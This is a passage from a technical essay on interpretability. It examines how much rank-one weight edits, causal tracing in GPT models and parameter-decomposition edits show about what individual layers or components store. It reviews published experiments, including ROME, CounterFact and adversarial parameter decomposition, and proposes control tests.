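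| Dataset | Original CLIP | Random factors | Factors from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 76.5% | 76.4% | 77.5% |
| Aircraft | 36.6% | 36.3% | 36.9% |
| Textures | 50.1% | 49.9% | 50.9% |

The three gains are between 0.3 and 1.0 points, all in the predicted direction, and the random factors lowered accuracy each time. Three gains out of three would happen by chance one time in eight, so the consistency is mildly encouraging. The table includes no measure of uncertainty, and the 0.3-point gain on aircraft could easily be noise.

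Small gains are not surprising from a small edit, so this result isn't strong evidence against the labels either. Varying the edit's strength would be more informative. If the labels are right, accuracy on flowers should rise gradually as the factors on the flower directions increase, until the edit begins to damage the model. The same factors should do little to improve accuracy on aircraft. Applying each dataset's factors to the other two datasets would test this without new labels. Each of the three datasets should have its highest accuracy with its own factors.

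### Rebuilding directions from their labels

Gentile and colleagues also tested how much of a direction its label captures. They replaced the last layer's singular vectors with vectors rebuilt from the chosen concepts and measured classification accuracy on several datasets. Accuracy fell negligibly, even though the rebuilt vectors did not match the originals exactly.

How much this shows depends on what happens without the layer's heads. Gentile and colleagues include this baseline, in which they zero every head in the layer. A useful measure is the share of the heads' contribution that survives:

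$$\frac{\text{accuracy with rebuilt vectors} - \text{accuracy with heads zeroed}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy with heads zeroed}} .$$

Suppose using the rebuilt vectors lowers the score by 1 point. The labels then preserve 95% of what the heads contribute if zeroing the heads lowers the score by 20 points, but only half if zeroing lowers it by 2. The same 1-point drop can therefore be strong or weak support for the labels, and this may differ between datasets. Zeroing also disturbs the model in ways unrelated to lost information, which tends to make the baseline too low and the labels look better than they are.

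Image vectors and caption vectors occupy different regions of CLIP's shared space, so Gentile and colleagues add the average image vector to each reconstruction before converting it back. All the rebuilt directions therefore share a component that doesn't come from their labels. Comparing with wrong labels would control for this shared component, much as Hayes and colleagues compared each head's program with programs from the wrong category. The researcher would rebuild each direction from the five concepts that belong to another direction in the same head. If the "ocean beach" direction worked just as well when rebuilt from the concepts for "two girls", high accuracy after reconstruction would be no evidence for either label.

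## Overwriting a stored fact with a rank-one edit

Ablating a direction or scaling its singular value only changes the strength of something the model already computes. A rank-one edit can also write something new, and researchers have used it mostly to test labels of the form "this layer stores this fact". If a layer stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, overwriting "Seattle" with "Paris" there should make the model say the Space Needle is in Paris, however the question is worded, without changing its answers about other landmarks.

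These edits usually work. But they work about as well at layers without the label, so a successful edit is very weak evidence that the label is right.

### How causal tracing produces the label

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

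1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and the model usually loses the answer.
3. The third run repeats the corrupted one but restores the activation at one layer and token to its clean value.

The tracing effect is the rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third. If the noise lowers this probability from 0.92 to 0.00 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.46, the tracing effect is 0.46, half of the drop caused by the noise.

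Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those. To find out which part of the network was responsible, they restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6.

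They concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. Some subjects didn't fit this pattern. For "Windows Media Player", for example, the decisive token was "Windows".

These results are not enough to show that a particular layer stores a particular fact. Restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, which makes it hard to single out one layer. Causal tracing also measures which activations are sufficient to bring an answer back, while the claim that a layer stores a fact is about its weights. They therefore tested the claim by editing the weights.

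### An MLP matrix as a key-value memory

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes the matrix $W$ that turns an MLP layer's neuron activations into the vector the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME treats $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the neuron activations at the end of "Space Needle", and the value is the vector that $W$ returns for that key, which is supposed to contain the information the layer stores about the Space Needle.

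Put all the keys the memory holds into the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values into the columns of $V$. Assume that training has made $WK$ as close as possible to $V$, in the sense of minimising the squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W K K^\top = V K^\top .$$

The edited matrix $\hat W$ should also fit the old pairs as well as possible, but it must return a new value $v_*$ for one key $k_*$. Adding the constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$ with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ gives

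$$\hat W K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top .$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C = KK^\top$ leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Since $C$ is symmetric, this means

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*} .$$

The expression for $\Lambda$ follows from multiplying the first equation by $k_*$ and applying the constraint. The symbols have these meanings:

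- $k_*$ is the key for the subject. Meng and colleagues average the neuron activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random texts that end with its name.
- $v_*$ is the new value. They find it by gradient descent, looking for an output that makes the model say "Paris" while its predictions after "Space Needle is a" stay close to the original ones.
- $C$ is the key covariance (without subtracting the mean), which records how often the memory uses each direction. They estimate it from Wikipedia text. Its overall scale cancels out of the formula.
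- $\Lambda$ is the direction the edit writes, and $C^{-1}k_*$ is the direction it reads.

The edited matrix satisfies $\hat W k_* = v_*$ whatever $W$ was before, even if $W$ contained nothing about the Space Needle or consisted of random numbers. The absence of the old fact therefore can't make the edit fail. The edit can fail only if no suitable $v_*$ exists at that layer, or if it harms the model's outputs on other inputs.

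### How the change spreads to other keys

The edit also changes the output for every other key $k$ that overlaps the direction it reads. The change is

$$(\hat W - W)\,k = \frac{k^\top C^{-1} k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - W k_*) .$$

The fraction is the share of the intended change that $k$ receives. Take a memory with two-dimensional keys and let $C$ be the identity matrix. The Space Needle has the key $(1, 0)$, another Seattle landmark has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the edit is meant to add $(0, 2)$ to the output for the Space Needle. The fraction for the other landmark is

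$$\frac{0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0}{1} = 0.6 ,$$

so its output changes by $(0, 1.2)$. An edit meant to move only the Space Needle to Paris pushes its neighbour more than halfway there.

The covariance can prevent this. If the memory holds exactly these two keys, then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix} .$$

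The second key has a dot product of $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$ with this vector, so the edit no longer affects that key. But GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per MLP layer and stores facts about many more subjects than that, so the edit can't leave all of them unaffected. The covariance reduces the edit's effect along the directions that ordinary text uses most.

### Scoring edits with CounterFact

To measure the results, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 facts, each with a false replacement. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a good edit should pass three checks. The model should prefer "Rome" to "Paris" on the original prompt, and do the same on reworded prompts. It should still prefer "Paris" for neighbours such as the Louvre. The table gives the percentage of cases that passed each check in GPT-2 XL:

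| Model | Original prompt | Reworded prompts | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuned at one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuned with small weight changes only | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Edited with ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method here that did well on all three. This result is good evidence that treating the matrix as a key-value memory is a useful way to design an edit, but it doesn't yet test the label, because it doesn't compare layers.

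Meng and colleagues compared layers using averages over many facts. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they generalized best to reworded prompts when made around layer 18, close to where the tracing effects peaked. The researchers took this to confirm that the middle layers store facts. But two averages can peak in the same place for unrelated reasons. Middle layers might be a convenient place to write new information because enough later layers remain to use it. If the label is right, then at layer 5, facts that trace to layer 5 should be easier to edit than facts that trace to layer 18.

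### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They took 652 CounterFact facts that the model could complete correctly. Many of these traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that researchers normally edited. They used ROME to edit each fact at layers throughout the model.

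They also replaced CounterFact's pass-or-fail checks with scores that run up to 1 for a fully successful edit. Let $p$ be the probability of the false answer before the edit and $p'$ its probability afterwards:

- The rewrite score is $(p' - p)/(1 - p)$ on the original prompt, the share of the possible increase that the edit achieved. Raising the false answer from 0.02 to 0.90 scores about 0.90.
- The paraphrase score is the same quantity on reworded prompts.
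- The neighbourhood score is $1 - |p' - p|/(0.5 + |p - 0.5|)$ on prompts about similar subjects. It is 1 if the edit changed nothing there.

The tracing effect at each layer was the largest value over all tokens, measured as a share of the probability that the noise had removed.

At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. Facts that seemed to be stored at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to overwrite there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to the results from all the layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

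The 94.7% mostly reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest, and provides little information about which of the other layers is best. The average rewrite score was above 0.96 at every layer except the last, yet the standard deviation of all the scores was about 0.32, which is possible only if edits at the last layer almost always failed. Most scores were therefore close to the maximum, which left little variation for tracing to predict.

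The paraphrase scores are a better test in this respect because layer explained only 27.9% of their variance. Adding the tracing effect raised this only slightly, to 30.3%. When Hase and colleagues averaged the three scores, the relationship with tracing was somewhat negative at most layers. So a ceiling on the rewrite score doesn't seem to explain the whole result.

They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with another dataset, with wider tracing windows, and with a localization method that zeroes activations instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, which they checked separately in case most facts were too spread out to have a single location.

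### Erasing, amplifying and forcing a fact

Inserting a false answer might be the wrong test, because a good place to write a new fact may not be where the old one is stored. Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the model outputs "Spain", and the original task makes it output "Sweden". The table shows the percentage of variance in rewrite score explained by layer alone, then by layer and tracing together. The fine-tuning changes five neighbouring layers and limits how much each weight can change.

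| Task | Goal | ROME | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make "Sweden" likely | 94.7 → 94.8 | 77.5 → 77.7 |
| Tracing Reversal | Restore the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 29.4 → 31.0 | 75.1 → 75.2 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 85.7 → 85.8 | 69.8 → 70.0 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" even more likely | 88.0 → 88.0 | 42.4 → 43.6 |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" likely although noise hides the subject | 42.2 → 42.5 | 63.4 → 66.6 |

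Of these, Fact Erasure most closely matches what the label predicts. If a layer stores the fact, editing that layer should remove it especially well, but the tracing effect hardly helped predict how well an edit worked. But the erasing edits were still optimised, so they could have lowered the probability of "Spain" by adding something that competes with it, leaving the stored fact intact.

A modest relationship returned for Fact Forcing, where layer and tracing together explained 3.2 points more than layer alone for fine-tuning. This task is nearly the same as causal tracing, because both start from a noisy subject and try to restore the right answer. Hase and colleagues concluded that the noisy input was responsible for the relationship, since changing only the target answer had made little difference. Even on this task, tracing added just 0.3 points for ROME, and always editing an early-to-middle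 layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

### What a successful edit says about storage

Outside GPT-J's last layer, ROME works about as well where the tracing effect is low as where it is high. A successful edit therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the probability that the label is right.

The problem isn't limited to facts. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) also found it when they optimised edits for truthfulness at random attention heads.

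Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where the model's activations carry information about a fact. Its results can be right about that even if they don't predict where an edit will work. Tracing also correctly suggested that editing at the last subject token would work better than at other tokens. A claim such as "MLP outputs in these layers help the model recall this fact" is therefore much safer than "this layer stores it".

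### Overriding a fact stored elsewhere

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose layers 4 to 9 each add one unit towards "Seattle", and the model outputs the city with the largest total. An edit that makes layer 15 add ten units towards "Paris" changes the answer to "Paris", although layers 4 to 9 still add six units towards "Seattle". An edit before layer 4 could have a similar effect if the later layers then process the subject as something in Paris.

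On this view, many layers *could* store a given fact, and some happen to. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit can show that a layer can store a fact, but not that it stored the original one.

The main difficulty with this explanation is that later layers depend on information from earlier ones, so it should matter where a fact enters the residual stream. The evidence is unsettled. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT as showing that layers can be swapped with little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study as showing that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Both could be true if swapping neighbouring layers is harmless and swapping distant ones isn't.

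### Activating a normally inactive pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer a more specific explanation that starts with activation edits along a single direction. Suppose an MLP layer has two neurons. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but its outgoing weights are zero, so it has no effect on later layers. The second could change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", but it is 0 for both landmarks. The layer therefore doesn't help the model distinguish the two landmarks.

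Now take the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and, on the Eiffel Tower prompt, replace the activation's component along $v$ with its value from the Colosseum prompt. The components are $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, so the new activation is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} - \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The edit used the difference in the first neuron to move the second from 0 to −1, a value it has for neither landmark, and this can change the answer to "Rome". Copying *both* neurons from the Colosseum prompt would have left the second at 0 and the answer unchanged, yet the edit makes it look as though the layer encodes the landmark's location.

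Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 XL. They searched for directions in MLP layers that would make the model assign one landmark's location to another, and found some that worked well. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that the output matrix maps to zero. It was also negligible when they replaced the layer's whole activation.

Removing an activation's component along a vector, $x - (v^\top x)\,v$, changes the layer's output by $-(v^\top x)\,Wv$, exactly as the rank-one weight edit $W - (Wv)v^\top$ does. ROME's edits are also rank-one, so Makelov and colleagues looked for a vector $v$, of any length, that would reproduce each one. In layers 20 to 35, the two kinds of edit were very similar. When they removed the part of $v$ that $W$ ignores, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. These edits could therefore work much like the two-neuron example,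 even if the layer had no role in recalling the fact.

The two kinds of edit matched most closely in layers later than those where tracing effects peak in GPT-2 XL. An explanation is most needed in these later layers, because edits there succeed without a strong trace. But the result leaves open whether edits in the traced layers replace something that was actually stored. Makelov and colleagues also compared the edits only by rewrite score and by how much they changed the layer's outputs overall. They did not test logically related facts, which rank-one edits often fail to update.

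Alternatively, the layer may use both directions, but their effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be common. In a separate task with names, they could still find directions with a strong effect after replacing the MLP weights with random numbers, which stored nothing about the task. They don't regard an inactive pathway as a defect in a fact edit, because the edit is meant to change the model. But the edit's success doesn't show that the layer held the fact.

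A more informative edit would keep ROME's formula but set $v_*$ to the layer's average output instead of optimising it to produce "Paris". This would remove what the layer adds specifically for the Space Needle, much like a mean ablation for one subject. If the layer stores the location, "Seattle" should become less likely, and the same edit at a layer with a low tracing effect should have a smaller effect. Self-repair could hide part of the drop, but a positive result would be much harder to explain if the label were wrong.

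### When the old fact returns

If an edit overrides the old fact without removing it, some prompts might bring it back. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. In one example, they edited a model to give a new answer to "The President of the United States is". The model gave the new answer to that prompt alone, but went back to "Joe Biden" when they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before it.

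The experiments tested three kinds of introductory text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question containing the old answer. The table shows how often models edited with ROME returned to the old answer on prompts based on CounterFact. Without the introductory text, the edits succeeded in at least 98% of cases.

| Model | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
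|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56% | 53% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60% | 49% | 68% |

Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that had already caused an edit made with ROME or one of two other methods to revert. Their results therefore show that standard scores can miss this kind of failure, but they don't show how often edits fail in general.

A simpler explanation than a surviving memory is that the model may be copying the old answer, which every introductory text names or describes. A useful control would repeat a different wrong answer, such as "Kamala Harris", the same number of times. If the model returned that answer about as often, the test would be measuring how easily the context distracts the model. If it returned the old answer much more often, that would be better evidence that the original fact was still there.

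Xie and colleagues traced the old answer's return mainly to attention heads in later layers. At the end of the subject's name, the new answer ranked above the old one throughout the earlier layers, although the added text weakened it. Later heads wrote the old answer at the end of the prompt. In Llama 3 edited with ROME, zeroing the strongest of these heads lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%.

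They also decomposed these heads' output matrices into singular directions. Removing the 10% of directions that contributed most to the old answer lowered its probability from 61% to 49%. This is a fairly weak test of those directions, because they were chosen for promoting the answer, so removing them was almost certain to lower its probability. But it does show that components outside the edited MLP layer helped to produce the old answer, so changing one layer's entry for a fact doesn't remove every route to that answer. These components may have retrieved it from a memory that the edit missed, or copied it from the prompt.

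### Retests on newer models

More recent work mostly supports Hase and colleagues, although few experiments repeat their comparison fact by fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B with a refined version of ROME. For every fact, they tried each layer and recorded the best result. They then compared this with using one fixed layer for the whole dataset:

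| Model and dataset | Best layer for each fact | Best fixed layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Llama 2 7B, CounterFact | 1.000 | 0.9995 |
| Gemma 3 12B, CounterFact | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 0.890 | 0.826 |
| Gemma 3 12B, WikiBio | 0.930 | 0.854 |

The scores measure how accurately the model gives the new answer. Using the best layer for each fact instead of one fixed layer improves the score very little on CounterFact and somewhat more on WikiBio. Even the WikiBio gain is probably overstated, because picking the best of many results for each fact also selects for luck. A fixed layer could work well because all facts are stored in the same place, but then causal tracing should be able to find that place. On WikiBio, layers chosen by tracing scored only 0.689 in GPT-2 XL and 0.682 in Gemma 3, well below the best fixed layer.

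The layer that tracing identifies may also depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives an example where the Eiffel Tower's location traced to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". A few examples can't show how common this is, but if one layer stored the fact, rephrasing the prompt shouldn't change which layer tracing identifies. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in three newer models, where formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule traced to earlier layers than specific instances of it.

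Other results are more favourable to tracing as a rough guide. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing identified the same early-to-middle MLP layers as in ordinary language models, and edits were most effective in a range that overlapped these layers. Because the overlap was only partial and edits also succeeded at many other layers, Park and Jo chose where to edit by testing the layers directly.

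*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a version of Gemma 3 that handles images and text, editing the layers chosen by tracing worked slightly better than editing the last three. The success rate rose from 94.8% to 95.2%, and a stricter measure of whether the edit generalised rose from 70.9% to 75.0%. These edits weren't rank-one, and the last layers are a weak comparison because Hase and colleagues had also found that editing the final layer works badly.

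Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) uses it to select six layers in Llama 3.1 8B, where the effect peaks at layer 4. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses it for Gemma 2 2B, but also compares eight candidate ranges of layers by editing the same 1,000 CounterFact facts in each. This comparison makes the second approach safer because it measures how well the edits work instead of assuming that tracing predicts their success.

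Localization might still help if it is finer than whole layers. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that choosing individual neurons produced more successful edits, with less effect on unrelated knowledge, than methods that rely on causal tracing. The finer localization might explain this result, but so might other differences between the methods. To test the label "these neurons store this fact", a researcher would apply the same edit to other, equally active neurons in the same layer and check whether it works less well.

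## Rewriting the output of one labelled weight component

A fact edit supplies both the trigger and the output of a rank-one change, so it can succeed in a layer that had nothing to do with the fact. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) kept an existing trigger and replaced only the output. They split a language model's weight matrices into small pieces, found one that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)", and changed its output so that the model would complete them as ":o".

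The edit worked, with fairly small side effects. This result is reasonable evidence about what activates the component, but almost no evidence about what it output before the edit.

### Splitting a matrix into learned pieces

A singular value decomposition can't give a matrix more directions than its rank, and the directions have to be perpendicular. Parameter decomposition drops both restrictions. It writes a weight matrix as

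$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c r_c^\top ,$$

where $r_c$ is the direction a piece reads and $w_c$ the direction it writes. Training determines these vectors, and $C$ can exceed the rank. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, an MLP output matrix has a rank of at most 768, but they allowed it 3,584 pieces. A matrix can then have separate pieces for more than 768 jobs, provided that it uses only a few of them at a time.

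The training has four goals. The pieces should add up to the original matrix, each should be simple, and as few as possible should matter on any one input. Removing any combination of the other pieces should leave the model's predictions on that input unchanged.

Without the last condition, the decomposition could be a lookup table. Someone could build a separate piece for every training text that reproduces the model's output on that text, and declare it unimportant everywhere else. Removing all the other pieces at once would then preserve the output, even though none of the pieces reflected how the model computes it. Removing only some of the others would ruin the output, so the last condition excludes this decomposition.

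Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 components, about 10,000 of which were still in use after training. On average, 205 of these mattered at any one token.

### Ablations chosen to do the most damage

A second network estimates how much each piece matters. For every token, it takes the model's activations and outputs a "causal importance" $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each piece. During training, the decomposed model then runs with the matrix

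$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, w_c r_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,s_c ,$$

where each $s_c$ is a number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, while a piece with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Training reduces the KL divergence between the predictions of the original model and those of the model with $W'$.

The main question is how to choose the $s_c$. An earlier method by some of the same researchers, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), draws them at random. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) also uses an optimiser to search for values that maximise the KL divergence.

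To see why this is stricter, suppose 100 pieces judged unimportant affect the logit of "lake", half adding 0.1 and half subtracting 0.1. Removing all 100 leaves the logit unchanged. Giving each piece a random strength also changes it little, because the contributions mostly cancel and their total has a standard deviation of about 0.29. But an adversary can keep the 50 pieces that add and remove the 50 that subtract, which raises the logit by 5 and multiplies the odds of "lake" by almost 150.

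An example from the paper's web version shows how much this can matter. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for a small set of pieces that could produce this prediction and found six:

| Treatment of all the other pieces | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|
| Removed | 0.895 |
| Random strengths | 0.969 |
| Adversarial strengths | below 0.0005 |

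The adversarial ablation shows that pieces other than these six also matter, which someone who tried only the first two ablations might miss. Among other things, the six pieces don't suppress the parts of the model that would predict a different word. When the researchers included the adversary in the search, they needed 150 pieces, and even then adversarial strengths lowered the probability to 0.443.

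### How robust the pieces are

An adversary with complete freedom would be too strict. Networks seem to store more circuits than they have dimensions, so even an idle circuit may contribute a little noise, and an adversary could add up all the noise that points the same way. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluated the decomposition, they therefore made the adversary use the same $s_c$ values for a batch of 128 texts, which makes it harder to exploit the quirks of a single text. The result still depended heavily on how long the adversary searched:

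| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have an average loss per token (the negative log-probability of the correct next token) of at most $\ln 50{,}277 \approx 10.8$. The longer searches therefore found combinations of "unimportant" pieces whose partial removal makes the model far worse than random guessing. Random removal strengths raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.84.

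Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that how much robustness is needed depends on which ablations someone might perform. This seems reasonable for a hand edit, since a person who changes one piece is very unlikely to find by chance a combination that took 320 steps of optimisation to find. It is less reassuring for the labels, because the importance network may wrongly mark a piece as unimportant on some texts. Those texts would then be missing from the examples used to label the piece, and the label might leave out part of what it does.

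The pieces also vary between training runs. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with different random seeds and matched each piece to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training, so different runs produce related but not identical pieces. The researchers point out that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. In that case, a label can be true of a piece even if another run would have divided the matrix differently.

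According to a comment in *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, VPD can find a piece that is active on nearly every token, but it would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them all the time. Labels for such general-purpose circuits are therefore probably less reliable than labels for something as rare as an emoticon.

### Giving every emoticon the same mouth

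Changing what follows every colon would be easy, but colons also appear in times, lists and computer code. The edit had to affect colons only when they begin an emoticon. Bushnaq and colleagues made it in four steps:

1. They looked in the MLP output matrix of the third layer for pieces that were active on the first character of emoticons, but had little or no activity elsewhere, including on the same characters in other contexts. They found six.
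2. They chose one of the six. Its label in the web version is "punctuation marks starting an emoticon".
3. They replaced its output vector $w_c$ with $-\alpha\,u_o/\lVert u_o\rVert$, where $u_o$ is the unembedding vector for the token "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength.
4. They left the piece's input direction $r_c$ and all the other pieces as they were.

The edited matrix is

$$W' = W - \left(w_c + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o \rVert}\right) r_c^\top .$$

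The minus sign is there because $r_c^\top x$ is negative when the piece responds to an emoticon. For example, if $r_c^\top x = -2$ and $\alpha = 3$, the edited piece adds 6 units in the direction that raises the logit of "o". If $r_c^\top x$ is positive on other text, the same edit makes "o" less likely.

The on-target measure was the average probability of "o" on tokens where the piece was active. There were two off-target measures, both based on the KL divergence between the original and edited models:

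- **Nearby tokens** are the 20 tokens before and the 20 tokens after a token on which the piece is causally important.
- **All other tokens** are tokens from the whole dataset on which the piece isn't causally important.

The nearby measure combines two kinds of side effect. The model processes text from left to right, so a change at the emoticon can't affect predictions at the 20 tokens before it. Those predictions change only if the piece is also slightly active there or earlier in the text. Predictions at the 20 tokens after the emoticon can change for the same reason, and also because later attention heads read from the altered emoticon position.

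### Comparison with trained adapters

As a baseline, Bushnaq and colleagues trained low-rank updates (LoRA adapters) to the same MLP output matrix. They trained the adapters to make the model predict "o" after the first character of an emoticon, with a penalty for changing predictions on the surrounding tokens. They used either 10 or 947 examples and varied the strength of the penalty. They also varied $\alpha$ for the hand edit, since a stronger push towards "o" usually causes more side effects.

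With 10 examples, the adapters had a better trade-off than the hand edit on nearby tokens, which they had been trained to preserve, but a worse one on all other tokens. With 947 examples, they did better on both.

The hand edit's advantage over the 10-example adapters slightly supports the label. The piece's existing trigger limited changes to the rest of the dataset better than the adapters learned to from 10 examples. But the hand edit also relied on training data, because the decomposition had been trained on about 13 billion tokens before anyone chose the piece.

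The better results with 947 examples don't count against the label, because an optimiser that can change the whole matrix will often find a cleaner edit than a person who changes one vector, even if the label is perfect.

Some of the hand edit's side effects may also come from the output vector the researchers chose. One more layer comes between the edited matrix and the output, and it can react to the added vector. This model uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so the last layer might partly respond as though the current token were already "o". Bushnaq and colleagues suggest looking for a vector that raises the score of "o" while disturbing the last layer less.

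They call the example cherry-picked because they chose emoticons after seeing that a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons. The example shows that such an edit can work, but not how often it would work for a typical label.

### The edit tests the trigger, not the original output

Leaving aside the last layer and the rescaling of the stream, the edit changes the logit of "o" by

$$-(r_c^\top x)\,\big(w_c^\top u_o + \alpha \lVert u_o \rVert\big) .$$

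The old output vector appears only in $w_c^\top u_o$, which has little effect once $\alpha$ is large. The result then depends almost entirely on $r_c^\top x$, which measures how active the component is. Writing the same vector into a component that responds to commas in lists would have made the model predict "o" after those commas. The edit would also have worked if the emoticon component had originally promoted ")", suppressed it, or done nothing useful.

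This matters less for the label "punctuation marks starting an emoticon", which describes only a trigger. It would matter a lot for the other five pieces, whose labels include "predicts emoticons and smiley faces" and "promotes emoticon completions after colons or semicolons". The same edit on any of them would leave the claim about predictions untested.

Those claims need testing because the labelling method doesn't use the output vector. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to 30 passages in which a piece was causally important, along with statistics on the tokens at those positions and on what the studied model predicted next. For every piece that is active at the start of emoticons, those statistics will include predictions of ")" or "D", even if the piece makes them less likely.

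The edit is also weaker evidence about the trigger than it seems, because the piece's own activity determined which tokens counted. Suppose the piece is active on 100 tokens, of which 70 begin emoticons and 30 are colons in code. A rise in "o" on all 100 would count as complete success. The 30 mistakes wouldn't appear among "all other tokens" either, since that measure leaves out tokens on which the piece is causally important. If the piece is inactive on half of the emoticons in the dataset, the model's failure to write "o" there doesn't lower the score.

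The *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, where most of the work took place, describes the piece as "responsible for recognising the eyes of emoticons" and says the edit demonstrates that VPD identifies "real computational machinery". The edit shows that the piece's trigger is real enough to use in this way. But "responsible for" suggests that the model relies on this piece to recognise emoticons. The same matrix contains five similar pieces, so removing this one might make little difference.

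### A test of both halves

To test the trigger better, someone who hasn't seen the piece's activity could mark several hundred emoticons in text, along with a similar number of colons, semicolons and equals signs in times, recipes and code. The researcher would then make the same edit and measure the log-probability of "o" at every marked position. If the label is right, that log-probability should rise at the start of emoticons and stay about the same at the other marked positions. For controls, the researcher could write the same vector into other pieces of that matrix, scaled so that each adds about as much on typical text as the original piece does.

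To test the output half, the researcher should keep $w_c$ and change the trigger. Let $r_d$ be the input direction of a piece that responds to commas. The edit

$$W' = W + \kappa\, w_c r_d^\top$$

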